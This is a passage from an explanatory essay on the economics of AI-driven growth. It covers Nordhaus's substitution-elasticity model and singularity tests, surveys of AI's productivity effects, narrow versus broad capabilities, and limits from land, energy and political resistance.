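The size of the economy would also eventually limit a feedback loop that runs through company revenue. If a company's revenue started at $50 billion and tripled every year, it would within seven years exceed Roodman's figure for world output in 2019. Long before then, its customers would have to produce much more to be able to pay. Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that AI companies "run out of GDP" among the arguments against acceleration.

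### Can information replace physical inputs?

Whether customers could produce much more depends on what else they need besides AI. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus argues that the answer depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour, energy and materials. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but that doesn't imply rapid growth in the economy as a whole. Nordhaus notes that people also need goods such as food, which electronic output can't replace.

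Suppose information accounts for 5 per cent of production costs and all other inputs stay fixed. The table shows total output, as a multiple of its starting level, when information becomes more productive. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution σ.

| Improvement in information | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
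| 1,000,000-fold | 1.05 | 2.0 | 16 | 2,600 |

If σ is 0.5, even a millionfold improvement adds only about 5 per cent to output. An explosion in AI software could then have little effect on the economy. If σ is above 1, businesses can keep replacing other inputs with information, and output has no limit. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation by Nordhaus in which σ is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. In the simulation, output growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

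The value of σ for today's computers may not apply to future AI. Most conventional inputs are labour, and AI that could do people's jobs would replace labour far more easily than a spreadsheet does. Nordhaus accepts this point. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and economist, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can, yet he didn't expect productivity to accelerate greatly. Nordhaus thinks productivity probably would accelerate greatly if Simon was right about computers.

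### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus derived several signs that should appear in economic data if a singularity were approaching, and looked for them in US statistics. *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, in Gulf News, summarises most of the results.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result for the United States |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices are falling fastest | no |
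| Productivity growth is speeding up | no |
| Prices of investment goods are falling ever faster relative to wages | no |
| The capital stock is rising rapidly relative to output | no |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, but slowly |

For the first test, Nordhaus used data on 89 categories of consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. When a product's price fell, its share of spending generally shrank, because people didn't buy enough more of it to offset the lower price. Fast-improving industries therefore tended to become a smaller part of the economy. This test matters less for a singularity than the others do, because in Nordhaus's model, shifts in consumer spending can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry. Unbounded growth in the model requires easy substitution in production.

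According to Hanson, the data contradict four of the six predictions that Nordhaus drew from the model. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

The tests are good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to a singularity. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do research, because a new feedback loop would barely affect national statistics at first. Suppose AI produces 0.1 per cent of an economy's output and its production triples every year. It would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and more than 5 in the fourth. Even with perfect data, an economist would see the first clear sign only a year or two before a boom of that size.

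### AI's effect on productivity so far

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten said that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

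These expectations imply a very weak economic loop. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, it will rise 27-fold over three years. An output gain of 0.8 per cent over that period would put w at about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of the 0.25 needed in the earlier example. Including growth in training compute would lower w further.

Executives may be wrong about the future, and few could have tested AI that works for days without help. Output statistics also miss some of the benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. They estimate that the benefit to users is substantially larger than the chatbot companies' revenue. But a benefit that people don't pay for doesn't finance more chips, so it adds little to the feedback.

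The survey therefore suggests that any acceleration now would have to come from AI companies' own research and budgets. It doesn't rule out a stronger feedback loop later, because w could rise as AI learns to do more kinds of work.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only narrow capabilities to speed up its own development.

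Broad capabilities accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them at a sufficient rate. Let p be the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If p falls by v per cent each time efficiency rises by 1 per cent, broad capabilities accelerate only if

m − v > 1

Suppose m is 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency is heading for a singularity. If v is 0.3, the left side is 0.9 and growth in broad capabilities slows down. If p starts at 0.5, broad capabilities can never rise more than about 5.3-fold, even if algorithmic efficiency becomes infinite. Gains in the rest of the economy would level off even during an explosion in software.

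Cunningham and colleagues think p might fall because data is scarce. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so existing methods may be enough to surpass human researchers at improving algorithms. But practical work often lacks both plentiful data and a quick way to check the result. They expect a narrow acceleration before a broad one, with rapid progress in mathematics, games and software and slow progress in messier fields.

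So far, their data don't show p falling. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about the same number of points for each doubling of training compute, over a very wide range, and their best guess is that v is close to zero. But benchmarks mostly test work that is easy to score, so the index could miss a growing gap between test scores and practical usefulness.

Progress on narrow tasks could also spread to other work. A system designed only to score well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples or how to keep learning while in use. Either would help AI with work for which data are scarce.

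### Land, energy and political resistance

Even AI with broad abilities would need inputs that society can't quickly produce more of. Erdil and Besiroglu think land and energy could be bottlenecks, but complain that most people who raise this objection never calculate how much growth these bottlenecks would allow.

Their condition allows a rough calculation. If scarce inputs account for 10 per cent of production costs and machines can supply everything else, b is 0.9. With r at 0.32, r + b is 1.22 and growth accelerates. The scarce inputs would have to account for more than 32 per cent of costs to prevent this.

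But their share of costs could rise as the other inputs became abundant. Suppose σ between the scarce inputs and all others is 0.5. With technology held fixed, b would fall from 0.9 to 0.68 once the other inputs had grown about fourfold, and the condition would no longer hold. On these assumptions, scarce land would end the acceleration, but only after output had more than tripled.

People might also prefer that other people provide some goods and services, such as live performances or personal care. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection often underestimates AI that could flexibly replace human workers. But if demand for human work persisted, it would have the same effect as an essential task that machines can't do.

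Governments could slow growth by restricting how companies develop or use AI. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously, but argue that preventing explosive growth altogether would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. Any country that refused could gain a great deal, and falling training costs would make the rules harder to enforce.

Local or national resistance can be enough to cause delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancelled projects over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. They also point to the reaction to Claude Mythos from the Trump administration, which had previously favoured leaving AI companies alone.

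Different restrictions weaken different feedback loops. Limits on data centres reduce how much computing power additional output can buy. Rules against using AI in medicine or law reduce the effect of better AI on output, and therefore the revenue available for more chips. Neither would stop a laboratory from using AI to improve its software on the chips it already has.
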